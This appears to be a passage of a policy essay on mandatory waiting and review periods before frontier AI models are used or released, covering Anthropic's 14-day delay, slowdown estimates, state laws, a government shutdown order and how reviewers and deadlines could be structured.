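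On November 30, Anthropic adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. This gives safety researchers the new model two weeks before the capabilities researchers they are trying to keep up with. But the two kinds of work overlap. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

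In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these waits would slow AI development. The figures are medians from the project's model, with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
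|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A 60-to-90-day wait at every generation delays development by less than the length of the wait, because the company keeps working with its previous model. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. In a 75-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days per generation, or 75 days over five generations. With a 14-day wait, it would lose less than three days per generation, or 14 days in total. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to Lifland's first column. If the new model instead made research four times as fast, the company would lose 37.5 days in each 75-day wait. The rule therefore slows development most when models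 are improving fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. In Lifland's model, the delay slows AI progress by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continued, so the delay mostly changed the order of its work. The security repairs are a better reason for the delay than its effect on the pace of progress.

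Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. By that standard, all the periods in this section are too short. But a two-week wait can still be worthwhile for a more modest purpose, such as letting a company test a model before giving it access to the code that will train its successor.

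### State laws and the White House Accord

California's Senate Bill 53 imposes reporting duties but doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing, so a company could finish its tests and publish the report with the model on the same day. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published safety plans and reports of serious incidents but doesn't specify how long a review must last.

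But California law lets the state fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so Anthropic could make its 14-day wait enforceable by putting it in the framework it publishes under that law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out, however, that this framework is separate from Anthropic's main safety policy. A promise that appears only in the main policy, or in an essay by the chief executive, may be much harder to enforce.

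The most recent federal initiative doesn't set a review period either. On September 29, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have a committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters does not mention any agreement on how long an auditor or evaluator should have with a model before its release.

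### Ninety minutes to stop a model

Governments can also rush decisions to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, including Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. De Mooy writes that customers discovered without warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on, under unpublished criteria and with no defined way to restore service.

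Ninety minutes may be long enough to make a decision in an emergency. If a model is helping someone attack a power grid, every hour of discussion can do harm, and a company can turn a hosted model back on if the alarm was false. It may therefore be sensible to shut the model down first and investigate afterwards. But a shutdown also harms people who rely on the model. A hospital that uses it to summarise patient records, for example, may have no replacement ready. This harm grows each day, so the fast decision needs a proper review soon afterwards.

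*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a procedure under which named senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The order would remain in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, Anthropic's models might still have been off for nineteen days, but the government would have had to start justifying the order to a judge by the third day.

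The shutdown also shows that companies can be under pressure to accept a voluntary review. The executive order doesn't let the government block a release, but ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. A company deciding whether to decline the 30-day review must consider what other powers the government might use, so it may accept a longer or stricter review than the order describes. Outsiders would have no way to know if it did.

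### What the delay costs

Companies object that a review makes them lose their lead over competitors. How much they lose depends on what they may do with the model during the review. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every two months, and a 30-day review delays each release. Every model reaches customers a month late, but the models still come out two months apart, because engineers can build the next one while reviewers test the last. The total delay stays at one month. A ban on using the new model for research during the review also slows work on the next model, so the delays add up.

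Losing a month can still matter. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Under a rule that applied to all American developers, none would lose ground to another by complying. Foreign developers would still gain, although a month is short compared with the four that Anthropic gave up voluntarily. Lifland's much longer slowdown is harder to defend on these grounds because he thinks it needs far more time than the American lead over China provides, so he wants an agreement with China.

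A review can also keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. Under the executive order, the government's 30 days for review come before the release to trusted partners, so defenders may wait a month for a model that could already be finding holes in their software. It would be better to let a few vetted defenders use the model under supervision during the review. They would face some risk from an untested model, but the company could withdraw their access at any time, and their experience would give the reviewers more evidence.

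Smaller companies fear that fixed costs will protect the largest ones from competition. A $5 million review would add 5% to the budget of a company that spends $100 million a year on training, but only 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and ARI would cover only developers that use enormous computing power and spend at least $100 million a year on training. These limits protect start-ups and universities but, as Tech Trenches argues, don't help a company trying to catch up with the leaders on a fraction of their money. The regulator could charge developers according to their revenue and keep the length of the review the same for everyone.

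Secrecy adds to this advantage. Stan reports that mostly large companies saw the White House framework, and that the government generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company can design its next model and launch schedule around rules that its competitors haven't read. Publishing the procedure would remove that advantage and would do little harm to security.

### Who would do the reviewing?

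A minimum period can make the shortage of reviewers worse. Suppose five developers each release a frontier model every two months, or 30 models a year, and one team needs 20 working days per model. A team that works 250 days a year can review 12 or 13 models. Two teams could review 25, so the queue would grow by five models a year. A third team would clear it. If the government doesn't pay for that team, either companies will wait longer than lawmakers intended or reviewers will approve models hastily.

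The assumption of one model every two months is reasonable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 48 days later. If both releases had counted as significant advances, a 60-day wait before using the first for research would have ended after the second came out.

ARI writes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, so it would have government examiners do all the work at first. Private verifiers could join once a regulator had certified that enough of them were qualified. The developer would choose one verifier, and eventually the government would assign a second. The government's choice is valuable because a verifier who depends entirely on developers for work has a reason to be lenient. The government would also keep doing some examinations itself so that it could judge the quality of the private ones.

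Even a well-staffed review team may depend on what the company gives it. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts that they will be effective, because he doesn't see how to write requirements that a determined company couldn't satisfy on paper. A longer review period doesn't solve this, since a company could give evaluators 90 days with a model and still withhold the transcripts they would need to know where to look. Having evaluators work inside the company is a better remedy than adding another month, because they might notice that such transcripts exist.

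The problem is clearest with Anthropic's 14 days, because Anthropic judges its own compliance. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original November date for training the next model and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The delay probably happened, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

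A company could make the wait easy to check by logging every job that used the new model, recording each job's purpose, and letting METR's staff inside the company examine a random sample. METR could then publish how many jobs it had checked and how many it thought were really capabilities research, without revealing any training method.

Companies may also ask lawmakers for different rules than their leaders recommend in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later, Amodei called for the government to be able to block both releases and internal use if they posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic may have changed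 its mind, but he did not name a bill or a sponsor for the waiting period in his essay.

### When the period becomes a deadline

If a law requires a 30-day review, a company will plan its launch for day 31 and tell customers and investors the date. Reviewers who still have questions on day 30 will then have to justify a delay, as if they were causing it. A minimum period meant to guarantee them time will instead pressure them to finish, as the FDA's deadlines for new drugs do.

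The strength of this pressure depends on what happens when the review period ends. De Mooy wants a maximum period, after which the company could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This is reasonable, since without a limit officials could hold a model indefinitely because they disliked the company. The June shutdown makes that a practical concern.

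But automatic release also rewards a company for delaying the reviewers. If the company takes two weeks to set up their accounts, it uses up about half of a 30-day review and can still launch when the 30 days end. The sixty-day rule under which thalidomide was reviewed had the same weakness, except that Frances Kelsey could restart the sixty days.

A minimum review period would work better if it started when evaluators could run the version the company intends to deploy. Suppose the company delivers a model on working day 1, evaluators get it running on day 8, and they find a serious fault on day 15. Engineers finish the repair on day 20. A 20-working-day review that started at delivery would end that evening, before anyone outside the company had tested the repair. Starting the review on day 8 instead would move its end to day 27 and give evaluators seven working days with the repaired version.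 The launch would be delayed by the same seven days, which the company could have avoided by having the evaluators' accounts ready on day 1.

Late repairs need their own minimum review period, because a fault found on day 26 would otherwise leave the same gap. The rule could give evaluators at least five working days with any version whose safeguards have changed materially. Companies would then have a reason to report problems early and avoid last-minute changes.

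Reviewers also need options besides yes and no. De Mooy lists several: let the release proceed, add conditions, limit the deployment, delay it for a fixed time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Each decision would come with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. An evaluator with doubts about one dangerous ability could then recommend a release to fifty partners instead of having to either approve the model for everyone or block the launch.

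The default outcome when the review period ends should depend on how hard the next step is to reverse. If reviewers say nothing, a trial with a few partners could go ahead, because the company can end it the next day. Publishing the weights should require explicit approval. If reviewers need more time for that decision, they should have to name the missing evidence, say how long it will take to get, and defend the request if the company appeals. ARI goes further for disputed safeguards and would halt deployment until someone resolves the dispute. That is reasonable for open weights, but for a small trial it would let one stubborn examiner delay low-risk work.

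The company should also wait for the reviewers' findings before announcing a launch date. It would lose some publicity, but the rule would be easy to check. The rule would have prevented OpenAI from sending invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the tests began, and it would work for a 14-day or a 90-day review.
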